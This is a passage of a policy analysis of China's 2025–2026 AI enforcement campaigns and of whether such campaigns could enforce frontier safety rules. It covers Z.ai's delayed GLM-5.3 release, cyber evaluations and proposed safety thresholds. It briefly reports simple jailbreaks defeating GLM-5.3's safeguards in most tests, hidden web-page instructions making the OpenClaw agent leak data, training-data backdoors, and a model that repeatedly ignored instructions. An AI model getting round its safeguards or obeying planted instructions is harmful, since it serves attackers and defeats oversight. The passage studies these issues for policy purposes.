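The July notice names five companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists them as "involved" in an investigation, which makes them sound like suspects. In fact the CAC was presenting them as good examples. Its descriptions are brief:

- Huawei added a check on filing and labels to its app store.
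- Alibaba improved its matching of content against digital fingerprints of known material and its blocking of keywords.
- Zhipu built a model that reviews text and other media, with extra checks for conversations in which the user's intent flips partway through.
- MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek put anomaly detection into its collection and preparation of data, to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models.

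MiniMax's entry is the closest either campaign came to addressing catastrophic misuse. Viruses and phishing are ordinary cybercrime, but a developer that can spot requests for viruses could probably adapt the same system to spot requests for help attacking a power grid. Zhipu's extra checks would also help, since people often get round safeguards by starting with harmless questions and moving on to harmful ones later.

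Still, MiniMax could have blocked every virus-writing request it noticed without ever measuring how good a virus its model could write if a block failed. A filter on its own service also can't stop someone who runs a downloaded copy of one of its open models on another machine, as a serious attacker would probably prefer to do.

DeepSeek's screening deals with a different problem, outsiders who tamper with a model through its training data. If it works, it might catch a crude attempt to plant a backdoor as well as the advertisers' articles. It would not detect whether a model trained on clean data had learned to deceive its testers or get round its controls, which is closer to what people mean by loss of control.

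All of this is the CAC's account of what the companies did. The CAC did not say how many attempts MiniMax blocked, how many samples DeepSeek rejected, or whether an official had checked.

The September notice names more companies but gives less detail about their models. The CAC credited the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao (from Tencent), Qwen and Ernie Bot (from Baidu) with stricter review of training data, tighter limits on output and better labelling. 羊城派 adds that officials had pressed the companies to inspect themselves, particularly for material harmful to minors. Neither notice mentions Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, so the public results include nothing about it. The omission proves little, because the CAC was only giving examples.

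### Penalties during and after the campaigns

Regulators did punish some large developers. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned apps over labelling that year, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. ByteDance owns both, and this is probably the action that Asia Business Daily described as correction orders for three of the company's apps. In 2025, officials had named Zhipu's and Moonshot's chatbots over personal data, so the authorities are willing to embarrass a leading developer over labels or privacy. These cases don't show whether they would also delay its flagship model, which is a much bigger step than requiring an easy fix such as adding a missing label.

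Two weeks after the September tally, the CAC published ten more cases from its work on network security, data and privacy, this time without full company names. No further AI campaign seems to have followed by early December 2026, and the CAC's list of 15 September suggests how it enforces rules between campaigns.

Two of the ten cases concern AI. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) that offered AI chat and image generation without the required labels or safety assessment, and officials ordered the app offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several companies' models, also without the assessment, and officials warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) sensibly concludes that a company building on another company's model cannot assume the developer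 has taken care of compliance for it.

Several of the other cases have more bearing on frontier safety, even though they have nothing to do with AI:

- In Shanghai, attackers broke into the website of an electronics company that had used a weak administrator password since 2020. Officials fined it, partly because it had not reported the incident in time.
- In Beijing, an employee angry about a contract planted malicious code in an app with about 350,000 users before leaving the company.
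- In Anhui, thieves took more than 2,400 internal documents from a data company through a database that anyone could open without authorisation.
- In Henan, the local cyberspace office told a hospital to fix its security and then came back to check. The firewall and several other tools had stopped working because their licences had expired, and 700 vulnerabilities remained, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable.

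A developer could also lose its model weights through weak passwords, resentful staff or open databases. The Henan case is the most encouraging because the inspectors did not rely on the hospital's claim that it had complied. In the other three cases, the damage had already happened. The Shanghai company's failure to report was also easy to notice, because anyone who looked up its website in a search engine found illegal material. A theft of weights would probably leave no such trace.

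### The campaigns against the five kinds of frontier rule

| Frontier safety rule | Nearest thing the campaigns covered | Absent from the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Filing, content filters and the blocking of requests for malware | Tests for biological, serious cyber or loss-of-control risk |
| Limits on publishing weights | Management of open-source models; removal of nine datasets | Any model whose weights officials blocked or took down |
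| Protection of weights from theft | Nothing specific | Checks on who could copy a model, or attempts to break in |
| Incident reporting | Complaint channels for the public | Developers' reports of their own serious incidents |
| Limits on training or internal use | Lawful sources and poisoning of training data | Limits on computing power, or on models at work inside a company |

The campaigns came closest to enforcing testing before release. Failure to file came first on the first-phase list in both years, and Huawei's check now makes it hard for an unfiled app to reach users of Huawei phones, even if no official finds it. The check would miss weights that a developer posts online for download.

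The local offices also had some influence over how companies tested. In Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, officials had companies improve how well their filters understood meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat the same questions after every change to a system to check that earlier fixes still work. A developer could run a set of questions about pathogens in the same way. But the campaign's purpose was to improve filters and clean up training data, and the CAC reported no test of how much a model could help an attacker who got past the filter.

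The nine datasets are the only open-source material in the tallies, and they are few compared with the 14,000 products. The CAC did not name them or explain what was wrong with them. Since careless management of open-source models was one of the campaign's targets, officials may have taken other steps that they did not count, such as telling hosting sites to change their procedures.

None of these results includes a frontier model that officials delayed or kept from release. Officials could have done this privately, since a conversation with a developer before a launch would not appear in counts of deleted posts or closed accounts. The public learned of the commerce ministry's talks about unreleased models only because three people spoke to Reuters.

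## The case that Beijing could enforce frontier rules quickly

Chinese officials have never publicly stopped a frontier model, possibly because they have never wanted to. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues that the government could certainly keep companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not think the risk unacceptable.

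If Webster is right, the long run of open releases shows how much risk Beijing tolerates but very little about its power to enforce rules. He concludes that the leadership hasn't yet decided how to balance open source with security and control. Many people took Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as a final endorsement of open source, but Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and control, and ended with a call for better measures against loss of control.

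His inference depends on officials knowing what they were letting through, and in the case of Kimi K3 they almost certainly did. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Reuters reported that month on the commerce ministry's talks about curbing foreign access to the best Chinese models. But the government would also have let K3 go if its ministries couldn't agree, so the evidence that Beijing has the power to intervene must come from cases in which it did.

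### A few companies with a lot to lose

The authorities acted very quickly in some of those cases. In November 2020, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after the company listed in New York. Beijing's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus came after the parties had agreed the sale. None of these companies was small, and the authorities did not have to wait for a new law to intervene in any of these cases.

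Frontier AI should be easier to regulate through campaigns than most industries. The CAC's 2026 sweep covered thousands of products, whereas perhaps ten Chinese companies can build a frontier model. Regulators know all of them and could call their chief executives to a single meeting.

The companies also depend on official permission for much of what they do. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) gives filing details for the models and algorithms behind its website, phone and computer apps, and mini-programs. If the CAC suspended the Kimi service, Moonshot could lose all these products in China at once. App stores could remove the phone apps even sooner, as they did with Didi.

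Officials could also pressure developers by restricting their computing power. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups have too few advanced chips to serve their users comfortably while training the next model. Z.ai has said it trained some of its models on Huawei chips (Knight 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). If officials told Huawei and the big cloud companies to stop supplying a developer, that developer would struggle to find replacements. Alibaba would be harder to pressure this way because it runs its own cloud.

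Developers also need the state's goodwill for money. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong and plans to list in Shanghai, which would require mainland regulators' approval. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) finds that government support played a substantial part in developing China's open models and might not continue. A company hoping for a listing or subsidised computing has good reason to agree to an informal request.

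The Communist Party could also settle disputes between ministries. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi chairs. If the commerce ministry wanted to protect exports while the security ministries wanted a model held back, the commission could decide and every agency would have to comply. A campaign is a natural way to carry out such a decision, and officials used one to close Bitcoin mines in 2021.

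These levers fit some of the five kinds of frontier safety rule better than others. This is an inference, since no official has publicly used any of the levers to enforce such rules.

| Lever | Rule it reaches best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Testing before release | Models with no public service in mainland China |
| App stores | Testing before release | Weights that people download from a website |
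| Export registration | Limits on publishing weights | The form does not ask how dangerous the model is |
| Cloud and chips | Limits on training | Smaller runs on computers the developer already has |
| Funding and listings | Protection of weights, if investors or officials demand a security check first | Weaknesses the check fails to find |
| Summons | Limits on publishing weights | Conduct that executives can hide or don't know about |
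| Party authority | Limits on publishing weights, where ministries disagree most | Shortage of people who can judge a model |

The middle column doesn't include incident reporting. Officials can punish a company for hiding an incident they have heard about, but all these levers also give the company a reason to hide incidents.

Beijing has the most power over the publication of model weights. Officials can forbid it in one sentence, and any breach is public. Companies can also survive without publishing. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, a decision Webster attributes to business strategy. It went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

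Officials may also have some warning. The Chinese experts Webster spoke to expect American developers to run into extraordinary dangers first, because the leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was about four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, in April 2026, and Z.ai announced a model with similar abilities in August. Although four months is too short to pass a Chinese AI law, it is ample time to summon ten companies and about as long as the CAC's whole 2026 campaign.

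### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release before.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, the score more than doubled, from 24.4% to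 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Z.ai ran or arranged two sets of tests that are easy to confuse. In one set, before the announcement, it worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) calls these trials "red-teaming" and reports that they uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. The trials showed that the model was good at finding flaws in other people's software, but they did not show whether its safeguards would stop a criminal.

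The second set covered the two-week delay. Z.ai said selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings while it strengthened its safeguards, which included a system to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would have access to the most sensitive cyber functions. The model card gives benchmark scores and test settings but no results from the two weeks, so outsiders cannot tell what the partners tried, what they found or what would have made Z.ai wait longer.

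The delay applied more strictly to the weights than to access to the model. Knight described a limited release to trusted partners on 18 August, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, listed subscriptions and API prices for GLM-5.3 while its weights were still due. Z.ai could apparently earn money from the model before it gave the weights away, so the delay would have cost it fairly little.

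The weights came out on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day that Z.ai had published them the previous evening. Other reports have blurred the date:

- On 27 August, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) covered the release of a separate, smaller model with a similar name.
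- Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German AI site, writes that the announced date had passed, but also gives 28 August for the weights. Z.ai had promised only "about" two weeks, so any slip was tiny.
- EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared on 22 October, and its headline makes the release sound new. The article itself cites the US standards agency NIST for a release two weeks after 14 August.

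No official request for the delay is publicly known. Z.ai's stated reason was that the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders, and Baptista and Chen's report mentions no order. The CAC could also have taken credit a few days later, when it published the results of its summer campaign, but did not.

Z.ai had recently taken part in the commerce ministry's talks, and officials could still have privately asked it for caution without leaving any record. Or the company may have guessed what they would want. It also had a commercial motive, because a staged release invited comparison with Anthropic's handling of Mythos and presented GLM-5.3 as powerful enough to need that caution. Z.ai most likely made the decision itself, knowing that both the government and customers were watching.

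### What the delay achieved

The episode supports the case for quick enforcement in one respect: Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, held back its best model, kept to its timetable and suffered no obvious harm. If Z.ai could do this voluntarily, it could do it under orders, and so could its competitors. A six-month delay would be much harder, since by then a rival's model would probably have overtaken GLM-5.3.

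The safety benefit seems to have been small. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a direct competitor that sells closed models, so their description of the safeguards as not "meaningful" deserves some caution. But their finding is plausible, because Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

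Testers without a competing product confirmed these abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable at cyber tasks of the open models it evaluated, though about four months behind the US frontier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

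The licence adds little protection. IT之家 reported that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A criminal group running the model on its own machines needs no review, and would presumably ignore a licence anyway. The model's download page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

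An official who wanted only a delay would have been satisfied on 28 August. Ensuring a safe release would have required seeing the partners' results and setting a standard for passing. Officials can easily order a delay through a campaign notice. They could also use a notice to impose the standard, but someone would have to write it first.

### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Moonshot has reportedly also restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The 29 October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* carried the item as "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

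Some restriction was clearly needed. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. K3 was less skilled than the best US models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off.

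The government may have influenced Moonshot, since Announcement No. 48, which proposes to restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, had come out less than two weeks before the newsletter. But Moonshot could equally have been responding to the foreign tests, to Z.ai's example or to worried customers, and no order to the company is publicly known. Like the GLM-5.3 delay, Moonshot's action is evidence that a Chinese developer can limit a dangerous ability when it chooses to. It came three months after Moonshot published K3's weights, so it could not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

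### Violations that officials cannot see

The argument from state power is weakest for violations that leave no public trace. Beijing could have stopped Z.ai from uploading GLM-5.3, but that doesn't mean it could have found out whether Z.ai's partners had tested the model properly, whether someone had already stolen the weights, or what the model had been doing inside the company before 14 August.

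The best reply for defenders of quick enforcement is probably that severe punishment may make up for poor detection. In an invented example, a developer gains 100 million yuan by skipping tests and releasing a month early, but would lose 50 billion yuan if officials found out and closed it down. If the chance of discovery were above 1 in 500, cheating would lose money on average. Few governments can threaten to close a company as credibly as China's can, and an employee with a grudge could tip off officials.

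Threats work only against a company that knows it is breaking the rules. Z.ai did not expect GLM-5.3's cyber skills to grow as fast as they did. A developer that runs weak tests in good faith and believes its model is harmless has no reason to fear a summons. Threats could even make matters worse if engineers learned that looking hard for dangerous abilities only brought trouble.

Beijing could draft outside experts to inspect the models. The universities and security firms that worked with Z.ai evidently know how to use a model to find software flaws, and a campaign could send them to Moonshot or DeepSeek with orders to report to the government. The shortage of competent inspectors therefore looks less severe for cyber risk than for biology or loss of control. The inspectors would still need access to the real model, enough computing power and time, and the freedom to report bad news about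 companies that may also be their customers.

Officials might also choose rules that are harder to check than a ban on open weights. Webster points out that after a scare over biological weapons, Beijing could allow releases to continue but tell developers to remove key information from their training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures would burden the industry less, so they may well appeal to officials who value what China gains from open models. But an inspector who only confirmed that GLM-5.3 had request screening, monitoring and refusal training would have passed a model whose safeguards usually failed, according to Anthropic's evidence.

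The state could quickly make an AI company protect its model weights with new locks, access lists and staff vetting, but even an order from Xi would not uncover a theft that the company had missed.

Rules on internal use would be even harder to enforce. GLM-5.3's dangerous abilities emerged during post-training on an existing base model, so there was no huge new training run that officials might have spotted from its demand for chips. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also used AI agents to build some of the simulated workspaces in which the model trained, and a separate agent to grade its attempts. So AI was already helping to train a stronger AI inside the company before there was a release Beijing could stop.

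## The case that campaigns cannot police hidden technical risks

Z.ai found out how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking by testing it. An official who had toured the company's offices a month earlier would probably have noticed nothing unusual. The argument against using campaigns for frontier safety starts from cases like this one:

1. Campaigns reward officials for results that they can count and report upward within a few months.
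2. Only skilled, repeated testing brings dangerous capabilities to light.
3. Developers know much more about their models than inspectors do.
4. Officials under pressure will therefore collect paperwork and easy cases, and the most dangerous models will mostly escape them.

The premises are largely right, but the conclusion also depends on who does the inspecting and what Beijing asks them to bring back.

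### Why officials go for what they can count

Officials reported the results of the 2025 and 2026 AI campaigns as totals of deleted posts, closed accounts and corrected products. A local cyberspace office with ten inspectors would have about 800 working days in a four-month campaign. If checking an app's filing and labels took half a day, the office could report 1,600 apps checked. If examining a frontier model took four specialists two months, the office could examine five and might have no violations to report. These numbers are invented, but few officials hoping for promotion would choose to examine the models.

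Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials treat numerical targets this way. Ling Chen, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the central government's campaign against "involution", or ruinous price-cutting, in property and electric cars. According to a summary in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), Chen found that local actors used tricks such as buying export data to reach growth targets. Those were economic figures, so the study supports the argument only by analogy.

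The 2025 edition of Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, described AI enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as campaign-style and "selective and uneven". This must mostly refer to content and filing rules, since China had few other AI rules to enforce.

Companies obey quickly when officials can see what they are doing. Rules on chatbots with human-like personas took effect on 15 July 2026, and platforms whose chatbots had more than 100,000 monthly users had to submit a security assessment. Before that date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature that let users create such chatbots, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Anyone could confirm this by opening the apps, but doing so would not show whether ByteDance's next model would help someone attack a power grid.

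A defender of campaigns can fairly answer that officials are pressed to count because they have thousands of services to check. With only about ten frontier developers, officials in Beijing could read ten full reports instead of relying on totals, but they would need someone who could tell a thorough report from a thin one.

### What it takes to find a dangerous capability

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes three kinds of test that frontier developers already use. A question-and-answer test measures what a model knows about a subject such as pathogens. An agentic task tests whether the model can carry out a job with many steps, such as breaking into a simulated network. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only other tools, such as a search engine.

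An inspector with a list of questions could run the question-and-answer test in an afternoon, but it is the least informative test, because a model may describe an attack correctly without being able to carry it out. Agentic tasks require a realistic test network and people who know how to bring out a model's full abilities. Uplift studies also require volunteers and can take weeks.

Repetition matters as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once has a 95% chance of missing this. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 59 attempts:

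1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

A criminal who can easily retry needs only one success, so the claim "we tried it and it failed" means very little without the number of tries. An official who doesn't know to ask for that number will accept the claim.

The results also go out of date. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at building working attacks. If a campaign tested every leading model in May, its results could be of little use for judging the models on sale in November.

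The developer knows what went into the training data, which prompts bring out a model's best work, and how the unreleased versions behaved. Chinese rules do little to give regulators this information. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of the AI laws proposed by scholars, China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

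Chinese developers publish little that would help outsiders judge the risks of their models. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also mention that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the findings. If that is true, DeepSeek knows something about its models that its regulators may not.

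### Authority without expertise

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The CAC and the police have the legal powers, but neither specialises in evaluating frontier models. Much of the relevant skill is in research bodies that don't regulate anyone, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

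China's evaluators also seem to lack the working relationships they would need. CAISI, the US testing centre, has worked closely with American developers, but Asia Society sees no sign of equally deep ties between Chinese evaluators and Chinese developers. The evaluators also don't appear to have the links to the police, and to experts on cyber and biological security, that would let them test models under classified conditions. Such links could exist in secret, but a campaign that relied on them would need more than one or two people with the right contacts.

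The shortage of people with both skill and power is not unique to campaigns. In the United States, CAISI cannot block a release, and developers give it access voluntarily. A standing Chinese regulator would also fail without good testers, but it could hire and train them over several years, while a campaign has to use whoever is available at the time.

The best counterexample is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly through China in early 2026. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes how the authorities responded. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of high security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which passed a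 million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators also restricted OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies.

The agencies did this quick, technically competent work without a formal AI campaign. But the experts could download and inspect OpenClaw without the developer's permission, and the flaws they found were of a kind that cybersecurity teams have handled for years. To inspect an unreleased model on Moonshot's servers, they would need the company to give them access, and they would be looking for less familiar flaws.

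### Who could do the testing

China has several bodies that might supply the missing skill, but none is known to have the power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

| Body | What it can test | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's planned benchmark | 31 risks, including data leaks and false statements | Recruits companies to help build it |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | On paper, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse | Companies sign up, or publish their weights |
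| TC260's AI safety working group | Nothing itself; it writes standards | A mandatory standard could require access |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Nothing itself; some members test models | Whatever its members can arrange |
| Private assessors | Models that clients share or the public can use | By contract, or after release |

The industry ministry's benchmark is the newest. In July 2026 a ministry-led institute advertised for companies and experts to help build it, saying that existing frameworks were not good enough. Chen lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the technical standard for filing, so the institute probably wants to measure familiar risks more rigorously. Its planned stress tests also cover "jailbreaks", prompts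 that get round a model's safeguards. Those tests would help against misuse by showing how well the safeguards hold, but they would not measure how much damage the model could do without them.

CAICT's benchmark has a more relevant list of risks. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the list, and its first results that year were about agents that run on users' own devices, according to *AI Safety in China*.

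A bigger weakness is that a developer with a worrying model can choose not to register for CAICT's tests. CAICT tests the companies that register in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu on how safely they handled code, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium. But ChinAI notes that most of the results were anonymous, so customers could not tell which models to avoid. All three companies publish weights, so CAICT could have tested many of their models without asking, but only once the weights were available to everyone.

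State testers may also test most thoroughly for the risks they find most plausible. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* describes a state-affiliated think tank that found most coding models poorly protected against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Opinion may have changed since, given how Framework 3.0 treats loss of control.

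TC260's new working group on AI safety is more promising because it puts people who test models in regular contact with people from the security system. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has chaired it since March 2026. The vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre that evaluates information technology security, and CAICT.

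At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Yet TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, were mostly about nearer problems: human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, personal data and grading the security of applications. A standard on dangerous-capability tests could come from the work on agents or guardrails, but companies could ignore it unless the government made it mandatory.

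The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Because the association is a network of existing institutions, Beijing didn't have to choose one of them to lead, but nobody was put in charge of testing. Some members do run tests, including on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. A year later, Asia Society still described the association as a network that doesn't test models itself.

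Private assessors are plentiful by comparison. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market that ranges from online vendors who promise to get a product through filing to more formal safety firms. The government's list of approved companies has passed 6,000. A vendor whose client wants approval has good reason to find problems the client can fix quickly, but much less reason to look for one that would force the client to cancel the launch.

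Some testers are more independent. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors frontier risks, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Officials could learn a lot from such results, but a platform like this can test only models that outsiders can already use.

A campaign could help for a few months. The CAC can already inspect providers of public services, and a campaign notice could assign the Shanghai laboratory's testers to accompany its inspectors, combining the testers' expertise with the CAC's authority. But the testers would leave when the campaign ended, and developers would keep releasing new models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two law scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess the risks of open-source AI together.

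### Thresholds fixed in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require every frontier developer to keep a frontier safety policy. In this document, a company sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits to testing for them, specifies the safeguards it will apply at each one, and plans for emergencies. The basic form is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to do X can still agree on the promise.

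The proposal fits into a system that Chinese officials know well. The Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and recovery, which includes learning from what happened. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 mentions AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Safety policies would supply much of the content for the first two phases, which otherwise set out goals but few concrete measures.

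A developer would add the policy to the documents it must already keep for filing, and add tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to its security assessment. The policy would include several thresholds above the abilities of the developer's current model. The government could set these thresholds itself or, as California does, let developers choose their own. But tying the policy to filing would preserve filing's main gap, because a developer with no public service in mainland China would still not be covered.

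Using filing this way isn't a new idea. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk that seems to date from 2024, Ng pointed out that officials could add biological weapons to developers' self-assessments if they became worried enough. In February 2024, TC260 told providers in a document to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological weapons, but it set no concrete tests. In May, the first draft of the national standard that followed left those risks out. The drafters evidently knew about the dangers but were not ready to make companies measure them.

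Companies have been slow to write such policies voluntarily. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that none had done so by December 2025, nor had several signatories elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent when Chinese companies renewed their domestic safety commitments in July 2025.

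Companies can also weaken their written policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing in effect that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. A legal duty on all Chinese developers would address part of this problem, although their American rivals would remain free to continue.

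Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that safety policies work best for dangers people can foresee and measure, and that they still rely on companies to test themselves honestly. The developer would therefore still have an advantage over the inspector, but a policy would give the inspector a written standard, a schedule and dated results to check, which is considerably more than Chinese officials have now.

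### One cyber threshold through the four phases

A hypothetical threshold could be that a model, working alone, completes any one of 13 simulated attacks on company networks at least once in 60 attempts. GLM-5.3 would very probably have crossed it, since it completed three of 13 such attacks in Irregular's tests.

During prevention and preparedness, the developer writes down the threshold and what it will do if a model reaches it: keep the weights private, allow only verified customers to use the cyber functions, limit which employees can copy the model, and tell the CAC within a day. It also sets a lower warning line, such as completing half the steps of any attack. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use the same idea in their risk framework, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept.

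A campaign could do much at this stage. The CAC could give all ten or so developers three months to adopt a policy, summon those that missed the deadline and report a meaningful total. An official with modest training could check that each policy named the tests, the number of attempts, the dates and the person responsible.

Some developers would set the threshold so high that no model would reach it. Officials could catch the worst cases by asking what each policy would have required for GLM-5.3 and sending back any that would have allowed its release without restrictions. They could also use GLM-5.3 to check each developer's testers. Its weights are public and outsiders have already measured its abilities, so if a developer's team cannot get it to complete a single attack, the team isn't good enough.

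Monitoring and early warning would be harder for a campaign. Each developer would run the test after every major round of post-training and at least every three months. Ten developers would therefore run at least 40 rounds a year, and an outside team could repeat ten of them, a quarter of the minimum. A permanent centre could manage this, but a four-month campaign would cover only one or two rounds from each company. Developers would also have to watch for customers who seemed to be preparing attacks, and cloud companies would look for models copying themselves without permission. A campaign could pay for the test networks and establish the outside team's right of access, but somebody else would have to keep the tests going.

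Suppose a new model completes an attack on its 41st attempt. In the response phase, the developer withholds the weights and restricts access, including for its own staff, as its policy requires. If it hesitates, campaign methods become useful again. Officials can summon the executives that afternoon and have app stores and cloud providers cut off the service, and they would know what to demand because the company has already written down what it must do. TC260's emergency guide would help less, since it sorts security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and a bad test result with no victim may not fit any of them.

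A campaign could do real harm during recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, in which a company works out what went wrong without punishing the people who admit to mistakes. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Chinese campaigns, however, publicise offenders as a warning to others. If the CAC made an example of the developer that found the problem on attempt 41, other developers would have a good reason to stop looking sooner.

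## The case that industrial goals would cut a campaign short

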